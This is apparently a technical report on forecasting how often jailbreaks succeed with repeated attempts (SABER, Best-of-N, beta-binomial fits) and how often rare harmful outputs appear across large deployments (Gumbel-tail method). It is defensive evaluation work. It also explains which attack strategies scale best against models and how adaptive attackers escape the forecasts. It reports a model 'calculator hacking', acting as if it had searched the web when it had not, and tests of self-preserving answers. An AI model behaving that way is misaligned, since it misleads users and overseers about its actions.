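Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used the same 159 requests in an earlier experiment, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. They sent up to 10,000 random variations of each request, without using the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one. They jailbroke Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once on 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000.

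For most models, success grew regularly enough to fit a simple formula,

−log(pass@N) = a × N^(−b)

where N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants that differ from model to model. When pass@N is close to 100%, the left side nearly equals the share of requests that still resist. The formula then means that every tenfold increase in attempts shrinks this share by the same factor. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the results at 10,000 (or 7,200 for attacks using images and sound). The average error was 4.6 percentage points, and the predictions were consistently too low where the final success rate was high.

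This slow, regular growth is a little surprising. If a request has a fixed success rate of 1% per attempt, the chance that every attempt fails is 37% after 100 attempts but only 0.004% after 1,000. That chance falls exponentially for a single request, so why doesn't the average over 159 requests do the same?

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the shape of the curve depends on the hardest requests. Easy requests succeed early. After N attempts, most of the requests that have not yet succeeded have per-attempt success rates around 1/N or lower, so their share depends on how many requests have rates that low. They proved that if the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of requests with no success eventually falls as N^(−b). The converse also holds under mild conditions.

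Their result also explains why success against Meta's Llama 3 8B grew faster than the formula allows. Every request succeeded against this model within the attempts available, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the growth of the average success rate.

### Two errors in opposite directions

Two simple forecasts go wrong because they mishandle these hard requests. The pooled formula overstates the average pass@N, as in the ten-task example earlier.

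The remedy was to calculate pass@N for each task from its own rate and then average the results. But an evaluator has only the observed rates, and using those makes the opposite error. A task with no successes in 100 attempts gets a rate of zero, so the calculation treats success as impossible. A task with one success gets a rate of 1%, which gives it a 99.996% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. The estimate of pass@1,000 is therefore almost the same as the share of tasks with at least one success in the test, which is the observed pass@100.

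Some tasks with no successes in 100 attempts will have low but nonzero success rates. At a rate of 0.5%, an attack fails 100 times in a row 61% of the time, yet succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts more than 99% of the time. A useful forecast requires an estimate of how many such tasks there are. If many tasks had one, two or three successes, there are probably others with slightly lower rates that happened to have none.

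### Deriving the beta-binomial forecast

The beta-binomial model turns this clue into a calculation. It assumes that each task's success rate p comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

The mean rate is α/(α + β). A smaller α puts more tasks' rates close to zero, and when α is below 1, the density keeps rising as the rate p approaches zero. Given a task's rate, all attempts on it are independent.

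A task with rate p fails N times in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. To average this over all tasks, we multiply it by the beta density and integrate over p. The multiplication only raises the exponent of (1 − p) by N, so the result is another beta curve, with β + N in place of β. The average probability of N failures is therefore

1 − pass@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, the area under p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) between 0 and 1. The same ratio can be written as a product:

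β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails when all earlier ones have failed. After j failures, the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(α + β + j). This probability falls as j grows because a longer run of failures is stronger evidence that the task is hard.

Once j is large, the chance of success on the next attempt is roughly α/j. A surviving share that shrinks by a fraction α/j at each step falls in proportion to N^(−α), which gives the approximation

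1 − pass@N ≈ C × N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When at least one attempt has succeeded on nearly every request, this is the same curve that Hughes and colleagues fitted, with b equal to α.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations. With these values, the mean success rate is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%, and C is about 1.69.

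| Attempts | If every task had the mean rate | Exact beta result | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% | 32.7% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73.6% | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 89.4% | 89.3% |

The approximation is poor at ten attempts and very good from about 100 attempts onward. Feng and colleagues also give a correction for small N, which replaces N with N + β + (α − 1)/2. This brings the figure for ten attempts to 40.7%.

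In this example, 26.4% of the tasks have no successes in 100 attempts. Using each task's observed rate gives these tasks a zero chance of success, so the forecast is that about 74% of all tasks will have at least one success in 1,000 attempts. Under the beta model, 60% of the tasks with no successes have at least one in the next 900 attempts, which brings the total to 89%.

#### From test results to a forecast

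An evaluator doesn't know α and β and has to estimate them from the counts. If a task had c successes in n attempts, the probability of that count is proportional to

B(α + c, β + n − c) / B(α, β)

The evaluator calculates this for every task, multiplies the results, and searches for the α and β that maximize the product. This maximum-likelihood fit treats a task with no successes as probably having a low success rate, not a rate of zero. It also allows the number of attempts to vary between tasks.

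Feng and colleagues got their best forecasts by combining the fitted α with the measured pass@n. If the approximation holds at both n and N, the constant C cancels when we divide one by the other:

pass@N ≈ 1 − (1 − pass@n) × (n/N)^α

This is called the anchored estimator. In the example above, 26.4% of tasks have no success after 100 attempts, and (100/1,000)^0.4 is 0.398. Multiplying the two gives a forecast that 10.5% will still have none after 1,000, so the predicted pass@1,000 is 89.5%. Anchoring to a measured value also corrects for some of the mismatch if the true distribution isn't quite a beta.

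### How well SABER predicted the results

Feng and colleagues tried three attack methods on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The methods were the random variations from the earlier experiment, a model trained to write adversarial text (ADV-LLM), and a reasoning model that rewrites requests (Jailbreak-R1). Two automatic judges scored the answers, which made twelve combinations of method, model and judge. For each combination, the researchers made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true success rates. They then made the forecast using only 100 of those attempts, chosen at random, and repeated it five times.

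The six combinations below all use HarmBench's own judge. The third column uses each request's observed rate.

| Attack and target | Measured pass@1,000 | Forecast from observed rates | SABER | Fitted α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% | 0.16 |
| Random variations, GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% | 0.37 |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% | 0.64 |
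| Random variations, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 99.97% | 97.5% | 99.7% | 0.99 |
| ADV-LLM, Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.44 |

Over all twelve combinations, SABER's average error was 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the forecast from observed rates. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the individual results average to 1.66.)

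The comparison makes SABER look somewhat better than it is, because the baseline does little more than repeat pass@100. Errors in percentage points also look small when attacks succeed on almost every request. With the second judge, random variations succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini on 88.6% of the requests, and SABER predicted 82.5%. Its predicted failure rate was therefore 17.5%, about 1.5 times the actual rate of 11.4%.

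SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the twelve combinations and too high in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and leave its cause to later work. Forecasting too low is the worse error in a safety test, because the evaluator would expect the model to resist repeated attempts better than it does.

### Fast and slow growth

The ranking of attack methods can change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted distributions give a single-attempt success rate of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for random variations. But random variations were ahead by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. An evaluator who used single attempts to choose the most dangerous attack for further testing would have picked ADV-LLM, even though random variations are more dangerous when an attacker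 can automate repeated attempts.

The difference comes from α, which is 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for random variations. Every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded by 10^(−α), which is 0.69 for ADV-LLM and 0.43 for random variations. The success rate therefore grows faster when α is larger. With a small α, an attack works quickly on some requests and almost never on many others.

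Feng and colleagues at one point state the reverse. They turn their formula around to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs for a target success rate,

N ≈ n × ((1 − pass@n) / (1 − target))^(1/α)

and then remark that risk grows rapidly when α is small, so that the required number of attempts can be "surprisingly modest". But α is in the denominator of the exponent, so a small α makes the number enormous. Suppose 26.4% of requests resist after 100 attempts and the attacker wants to reach 95% success. The formula gives about 800 attempts if α is 0.8, about 6,400 if it is 0.4, and about 410,000 if it is 0.2. Someone who followed the remark would rank the attacks in the wrong order. The error seems confined to that sentence, because the forecasts themselves use the formula correctly.

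Starting from the measured results at 1,000 attempts, the same formula predicts that random variations would reach 95% against GPT-4.1-mini after about 2,900 attempts, and ADV-LLM after about 22 million. The larger number is a very rough estimate, since changing α from 0.16 to 0.18 would reduce it to about 7 million.

The researchers checked this use of the formula on three combinations, with 200 attempts per request as the starting point:

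| Attack, target and judge | Attempts actually needed for 95% | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random variations, Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench judge | 484 | 466 |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench judge | 320 | 382 |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini, general-purpose judge | 223 | 197 |

These predictions are respectable, but they extend the data by a factor of 2.4 at most. All three combinations also have an α above 0.6, so the check doesn't cover slow-growing attacks, where a small error in α matters most.

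### Regression, and where to spend the attempts

Kazdan and colleagues published a closely related method three months before SABER. They also fit a beta-binomial model, but they cover mathematics and programming problems as well as jailbreaks, and they choose which tasks to sample as they go.

They give four reasons not to draw a straight line through success rates on logarithmic axes, which had been the usual approach:

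- The points on the line aren't independent. An evaluator estimates pass@1, pass@2 and so on from the same attempts. For a task with some successes and some failures, any one of these estimates determines all the others.
- The points have very different amounts of noise. For a task with a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, the estimate of pass@1 has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, and the estimate of pass@100 has one of about 48.
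- Some sets of tasks don't follow a power law at all.
- Where a power law does hold, it may only appear after many attempts, so a line through the early points can have the wrong slope.

An invented example shows how large the last error can be. Suppose the share of tasks with no success after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. The first term is larger at the start, and a straight line on a log-log plot through the values at one and ten attempts predicts that 0.5% of tasks will still have no success after 1,000. The true share is 5.1%, because the second term is much larger than the first by then.

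In Kazdan and colleagues' tests, the regression often predicted success rates above 100%. Hughes and colleagues' version probably doesn't have this problem. The regression as Kazdan and colleagues write it uses the logarithm of the success rate, but Hughes and colleagues took the logarithm twice, so their formula can't give a rate above 100%. The other criticisms apply to both versions.

#### Sampling the hard tasks more

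Kazdan and colleagues give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far. Ties go to the task with the fewest attempts. An easy task gets a success or two and then stops receiving attempts, so most attempts go to tasks that rarely or never succeed.

They support this with a formula for the ideal allocation. The observed success rate of a task with b attempts has a variance of p(1 − p)/b. A small error in p changes the forecast (1 − p)^k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that error. The variance of the forecast for this task is therefore roughly k² × p × (1 − p)^(2k−1) / b. To make the total variance over all tasks as small as possible on a fixed budget, the evaluator should give each task attempts in proportion to

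√(p × (1 − p)^(2k−1))

This expression peaks at p = 1/(2k), so for pass@1,000 the ideal plan gives the most attempts to tasks that succeed once in 2,000 tries. A task with a tenth of that success rate should get about half as many attempts, and a task with ten times that rate should get about 3% as many. Tasks with a 10% success rate need practically none, because at least one of 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed whether the true rate is 8% or 12%.

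The evaluator can't apply the formula directly, because it requires the success rates that the test is supposed to measure. Kazdan and colleagues also derived it for a simpler estimator than their beta-binomial fit. But their rule of sampling the hardest tasks came much closer to the ideal allocation than equal sampling did.

How much this helps depends on the mix of tasks. In a simulation with 64 tasks of evenly spread difficulty and only 256 attempts in total, directing attempts to the hardest tasks reduced the typical error for pass@1,000 from about 0.4 to 0.2 percentage points. An older way of fitting the beta curve had an error of about 17 points with equal sampling, so most of the improvement over that method came from the better fit. The simulation also matched the model's assumption exactly, because evenly spread success rates follow a beta distribution.

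Kazdan and colleagues found that their sampling rule helped most when a few tasks were hard and the rest easy. It gave little or no benefit when most tasks were hard, because there were few easy tasks to take attempts from. In safety tests of recent models, most tasks are usually hard. For example, 118 of the 129 scenarios in the browser test of Claude Opus 5 had no successes, so the evaluator would sample nearly all scenarios equally with or without the rule.

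### How far to trust the forecast

The beta curve fitted Feng and colleagues' data reasonably well. It passed their statistical checks in nine of the twelve combinations, was borderline in one and failed in two. But a good fit to 100 attempts doesn't guarantee a good forecast for 1,000, because distributions that differ only near zero can produce almost the same counts in 100 attempts.

Singh and Singh (2026) show in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that if an evaluator makes n attempts on each task, the distribution of success counts determines the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n. A forecast for more than n attempts also depends on the averages of higher powers, and two distributions of p can have the same first n averages but different higher ones. Adding tasks makes the known averages more precise, but except in special cases, only more attempts per task can reveal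 the others.

Simple limits also apply without a beta curve. If a share q of tasks has no success in n attempts, the share with no success in a larger number N of attempts lies between q^(N/n) and q. It equals q if the remaining tasks never succeed, and q^(N/n) if all tasks have the same per-attempt success rate. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, 26.4% of tasks have no success in 100 attempts, so pass@1,000 could be anywhere from 73.6% to 99.9998%. The two simple errors described earlier correspond to the two ends of this range.

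The full set of counts can greatly narrow the range. Singh and Singh used public data on a small Llama 3 model that had tried 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times each. Assuming no noise from having too few problems, 16 attempts per problem put the share unsolved after 1,000 attempts between 0.09% and 16.8%. With 64 attempts, the range narrowed to between 6.6% and 6.8%, and the true figure was 6.7%. A hundred attempts per task may therefore be enough in favourable cases, although a real test with 159 tasks has noise that this calculation leaves out.

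#### Tasks that never fall

Under a beta distribution, no task has a success rate of exactly zero, so the forecast approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Some requests may be impossible, for instance because a filter blocks them every time. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fixed share of tasks never succeeds, so the forecast levels off below 100%. But the evaluator can't determine the size of that share from 100 attempts. A task with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, just as an impossible task would, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts will probably succeed at it.

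The results for Claude Opus 4.5 quoted earlier show that a distribution can fit the early attempts well and still mispredict later ones. A beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 20.3 comes within one percentage point of the measured rates for one and ten attempts, but it predicts 83% for 100 attempts, and the measured rate was 63%. A very different mixture, in which attacks never succeed against 37% of targets and succeed 7.5% of the time per attempt against the rest, comes within one point of all three rates. This doesn't prove that immune targets exist, because other mixtures would fit too.

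Kazdan and colleagues simulated a case with the same problem. Half the tasks had a 30% success rate and the other half were impossible, so the true pass@1,000 was 50%. With equal sampling, their forecast was too high and improved slowly as the budget grew. The forecast approached 50% quickly when they concentrated attempts on the hard tasks, because long runs of failures pushed the fitted rates towards zero. This is probably the best argument for uneven sampling in a safety test, provided there are enough easy tasks to save attempts on.

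#### Other shapes near zero

A few unusual tasks can also make the fit inaccurate. In another of Singh and Singh's cases, a larger Llama 3 model solved 126 of 127 school mathematics problems in more than 20% of attempts at each, and solved the remaining one 13 times in 10,000. The beta forecast put the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts at about 1 in 100,000, but it was about 2 in 1,000. The forecast was too low by a factor of more than 85, even on the estimate most favourable to it. The corresponding success rates are 99.999% and 99.8%, a difference that would rarely matter to a defender. On their other three sets of problems, the beta forecast underestimated success, as SABER usually did.

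*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the beta distribution has the wrong shape near zero and proposes a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the success rate follows a bell curve. The log-normal has fewer extremely hard tasks than the beta, so the surviving share falls increasingly fast relative to a power law. Biroli fitted both distributions to the results of up to 100 random variations of each of 400 harmful requests, then predicted the results for 10,000 variations. On two small Qwen models, the log-normal forecast of the surviving share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other for the beta forecast.

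This is consistent with SABER's tendency to underestimate attackers, and is probably a reason to treat long-range beta forecasts as too low. It doesn't show which forecasting model is better at SABER's own task, because Biroli's fit used 300 responses to each variation, far more data per request than SABER needs, and predicted results 100 times further out. On the smaller model, the two forecasts were about equally accurate up to 300 attempts.

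Any smooth curve also eventually stops fitting a finite set of requests. Once attempts have succeeded on all but the hardest request, the average survival falls exponentially at that request's own rate. How soon this happens depends partly on the judge. One of Biroli's judges marked 4.4% of a set of responses as harmful, and another marked 0.3% of the same responses. Human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with 14% of the first judge's positive verdicts and 79% of the second's. An α fitted with the first judge describes how often that judge marks responses as harmful, which is very different from how often the model does something harmful.

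#### Too few tasks

The estimate of α comes from differences between tasks, so it is less certain with fewer tasks. For the Beta(0.4, 4) example with 100 attempts per task, Feng and colleagues' variance formula gives α a standard error of about 0.05 with 159 tasks and about 0.16 with 14, the number in Anthropic's computer-use test. With a measured pass@100 of 74% in both cases, the 95% range for pass@1,000 would be roughly 87% to 92% with 159 tasks and 78% to 95% with 14. The real uncertainty is larger, because these ranges treat the measured pass@100 as exact and the variance formula is unreliable for as few as 14 tasks.

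On HarmBench, using fewer requests raised SABER's average error moderately, from 1.7 points with all 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts to distribute, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely by making about ten attempts on each of 1,000 tasks.

Singh and Singh's result instead supports making more attempts on fewer tasks, which gives a less precise α but a better chance of noticing that the beta curve is wrong. Ten attempts on each of 1,000 tasks is a good plan if the evaluator already knows that the curve is right, but the forecast for 1,000 attempts would depend almost entirely on it. A sensible compromise is to make a few attempts on most tasks and many more on a random subset, and to check the forecast against that subset.

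If no attempt in the test succeeds, the likelihood is highest when every rate is zero, so the method forecasts 0% success however many attempts the attacker has. Extreme-value forecasts take a different approach to successes too rare to appear in the test.

#### Attackers who learn

Both methods assume that each task's success rate stays fixed across attempts, which excludes adaptive attackers. Feng and colleagues tested advanced attack methods, but these generated each attempt independently of earlier results.

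An attacker can break the assumption just by switching methods. Someone who started with ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1-mini and switched to random variations after 100 failures would soon do better than the ADV-LLM curve predicts, because random variations have their own success rate on every request, including those that ADV-LLM rarely breaks. An evaluator could handle this case by making 100 attempts with each method. But if an attacker invents a new method, as CAISI's staff did, the evaluator has no earlier counts to fit.

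## Forecasting rare failures across a whole deployment

The beta-binomial forecast covers further attempts at a fixed list of tasks. A deployed model mostly receives requests that aren't on the list, so its risk also grows with the number of different queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict this growth in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They tested Anthropic's models on 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast how likely the worst of up to 90,000 queries would be to produce a harmful response.

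### Three measures of deployment risk

Sending a query once shows only whether that one response was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead use the query's elicitation probability, the probability that a randomly sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. This is the per-attempt success rate p for that query, and it can be above zero even if the model nearly always refuses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. With randomness turned off, the model gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

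Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk from these probabilities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries in a deployment.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one bad response when the model answers each of the n queries once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

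The measures can disagree about which model is safest. Suppose three models each receive ten queries:

| Model | Elicitation probabilities | Worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency (above 50%) | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one query at 90%, nine at 0% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| B | two queries at 60%, eight at 0% | 60% | 20% | 84% |
| C | all ten queries at 30% | 30% | 0% | 97% |

Model A has the highest worst-query risk, B the highest behaviour frequency and C the highest aggregate risk. No query works against C even half the time, but C is the most likely of the three to fail at least once. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that aggregate risk could be high even when every query had a low elicitation probability.

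Aggregate risk is pass@n for attempts with different success rates. If each query is drawn independently from the same distribution, the expected aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p̄)^n, where p̄ is the average elicitation probability over that distribution. This pooled formula is wrong for repeated attempts at fixed tasks, but it is correct here because each attempt uses a new query.

Estimating p̄ is the hard part. Suppose one query in 10,000 always produces the behaviour and the others never do. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of the dangerous ones, in which case the tester would estimate p̄ as zero. A deployment of 100,000 queries would include about ten. A useful forecast therefore has to account for queries too rare to appear in the test.

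### From ten scores to a forecast

Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method. It has four steps:

1. Convert each test query's elicitation probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million becomes −2.6, 1% becomes −1.5, and 50% becomes 0.4.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the survival probability S of each, meaning the share of all queries that would score higher. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is about 1/1,000 for the highest score, 2/1,000 for the next, and so on.
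3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through these ten points. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
4. Extend the line to a survival probability of 1/n, where n is the size of the deployment, and convert the score found there back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. One of them is the Gumbel, which has a location μ and a scale β. Its survival probability is

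S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

For high scores the inner exponential is close to zero, so S is almost equal to it, and log S ≈ −ψ/β + μ/β, which is a line with a = −1/β and b = μ/β. The theory doesn't establish that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family rather than one of the other two. Jones and colleagues support that choice with an analogy to the scaling laws of model training and with their results.

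The forecast itself follows from setting S = 1/n:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

−log n = aψ + b

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

Equation 5 of the paper instead gives −(log n − b)/a, which has the wrong sign in front of b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses the same method and gives the correct form.

The sign makes a large difference to the forecast. For an invented line with a = −4 and b = −17.4, the correct formula gives the worst of 1,000 queries a probability of about one in a million, and the worst of 100,000 a probability of 1.3%. The printed formula gives more than 99% for both, although the test would have shown that the worst of 1,000 was nowhere near that. Jones and colleagues could hardly have got their results with the printed formula, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

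In this example, a hundred times as many queries raised worst-query risk by a factor of more than 10,000, whereas pass@k can never grow faster than k.

The same line gives the behaviour frequency. An elicitation probability of 50% corresponds to a score of 0.37, where the line gives a survival probability of about one in 160 million. To estimate aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing n random queries. They use the measured probabilities for common queries and the line for queries rarer than any in the test. They then multiply the probabilities that each response is harmless to get the probability that all of them are.

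### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each substance, and the researchers removed any query that already contained the key fact. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic had trained them. Because they had measured all the queries, they could use some as the test and others as the deployment, then compare the forecast with the actual result.

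For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test (the log-normal baseline), so ordinary queries determine the shape of the tail. The log error in the table is the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Result | Ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
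| Behaviour frequency, log error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

A log error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, which is large for a method that Jones and colleagues describe as high-quality. However, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. So the method's forecasts were usually reasonable but sometimes very bad, and an evaluator with a single test set can't tell which kind they have.

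The average log error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline barely improved.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The paper's introduction gives the same figure. The 72% covers all combinations of test and deployment size, including tests of only 100 queries, which probably explains much of the difference. The detailed results include tests of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 queries but not 900, so a reader can't check the 86% against them.

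The aggregate-risk forecasts started from 1,000 queries and went up to deployments of 500,000. Their log error rose only slightly with deployment size, from 1.14 at 10,000 queries to 1.36 at 500,000. This is less impressive than it looks because there were only 100,000 queries per substance. The larger deployments reused them, so a simulated deployment of 500,000, unlike a real deployment of that size, could not contain a more dangerous query than the ones already there.

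#### What counted as a harmful response

In most of these experiments, the elicitation probability was the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence containing the key fact. (The behaviour-frequency forecasts used the probability of a keyword within that sentence.) The researchers could calculate this in a single run of the model, but the probabilities were very small because a model can state the same fact in many other ways. Average absolute errors in worst-query risk were all below 0.02, and many of the large relative errors must have been differences between two tiny numbers.

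Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 responses to each query and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. For deployments of up to 10,000 queries, the log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability in the test as the forecast gave an error of 0.47. When no test query reached a probability of 50% but some deployment query did, the forecast correctly went above 50% three-quarters of the time. This result is probably the paper's best evidence that the method could be useful as a warning.

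Angell and colleagues have since measured the probability of any harmful response with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model would need. They alter the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful responses more often, sample from this altered model, and weight each response by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This technique, called importance sampling, requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester of a closed model couldn't use it.

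The method also applies to risks that don't involve an attacker. In another experiment, the "queries" were 100,000 system prompts like those companies write to set up an assistant, and the behaviour was choosing a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The log error for worst-query risk was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may be weak evidence of what a model does in real work.

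### How far ten scores can carry a forecast

The ten highest scores determine the whole forecast, and they vary by chance from one test to the next. With only ten scores, even the most efficient estimate of how fast scores rise with the number of queries has a standard error of about a third of its value, and that assumes the tail is perfectly straight. In the invented example, an error of that size would lower the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.3% to 0.16% or raise it to 5%. Jones and colleagues don't give uncertainty ranges for their forecasts, though they recommend adding them.

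Schwarzer and Niekum worked out why the forecasts tend to be too high when the tail is straight. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale it is on average closer to a one-in-1,800 event. The line therefore climbs too fast, which is consistent with the finding that only 34% of the worst-query forecasts were too low.

Other errors depend on the model. If the tail bends, a straight-line forecast will be too high or too low. The forecast can also be far too low when the deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test missed. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case using attempts to extract a password from a model. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. No method that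 uses only the ordinary prompts could have predicted how well the optimised ones would work.

They also tried the forecast on 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model begins its response with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecasts were too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the highest actual probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

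This result is worrying, but it comes from a harsh test. Schwarzer and Niekum used only 44 prompts for each forecast, less than half the number in Jones and colleagues' smallest test, and the quoted factors come from the deployment size where each model did worst. With a small Qwen model and a similar measure, forecasts for deployments ten times the size of the test were too low on average when made from 1,000 prompts and too high when made from 5,000 or 25,000. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the method's tendency to overestimate as a safety margin.

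#### The same queries in the test and in use

The forecast also requires test queries and deployment queries to come from the same distribution. Even small changes in wording can make a large difference. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways that weren't designed as attacks, and the probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

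The forecast still predicted worst-query risk well on held-out rewordings. But the held-out set standing in for deployment was only about 2.3 times the size of the test set, and the random split put versions of the same request in both. This shows that the forecast can work when test and deployment are very similar, which is easier than forecasting risk for new users' requests.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid the problem by generating prompts from an artificial distribution that anyone can reproduce. They estimated the probability of very long or repetitive responses, and the estimates varied substantially with the chosen distribution. They therefore present their probabilities as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often users will see such responses.

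An adaptive attacker changes the distribution of queries during the deployment. The attackers that Jones and colleagues simulated wrote all their queries without seeing any responses. Someone who notices that one wording nearly worked, and tries variations on it, will reach the tail much sooner than random sampling would. Collecting test queries from a beta version can make the forecast more realistic for ordinary use, but it doesn't account for adaptive attackers.

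### A forecast that met real traffic

OpenAI has compared its forecasts of average misbehaviour rates, but not of the worst query, with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had a new model write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model. Automatic graders counted the misbehaviour in these replies and later in real ChatGPT conversations with the new model. For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, the researchers revised their forecasts after the release but before looking at the results.

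Over three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This supports the assumption that past queries resemble future ones, at least for ordinary users and successive versions of one product.

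Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, but less useful where little had changed.

Williams and colleagues also point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Extreme-value forecasts are meant for failures that rare, but this comparison doesn't test that kind of forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum do test one, but on stored prompts, so how well the ten-score line would predict the worst query in a live deployment is still unknown.

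### One attacker or all users

OpenAI's rates combine everyone who uses ChatGPT. For GPT-5.4, the graders found disallowed help with violent wrongdoing in about 16 of every 100,000 turns. The rate is presumably far higher for someone who asks for such help in every message and almost zero for someone who never asks. The pooled rate helps estimate how many such responses ChatGPT gives, but it isn't any one attacker's chance of success.

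Even when all the queries come from attackers, the answer depends on how many attackers the evaluator counts. Suppose attack queries have an average elicitation probability of one in a million:

| Whose queries | Number of queries | Chance of at least one harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 attackers together | 1 million | 63% |
| 10,000 attackers together | 10 million | 99.995% |

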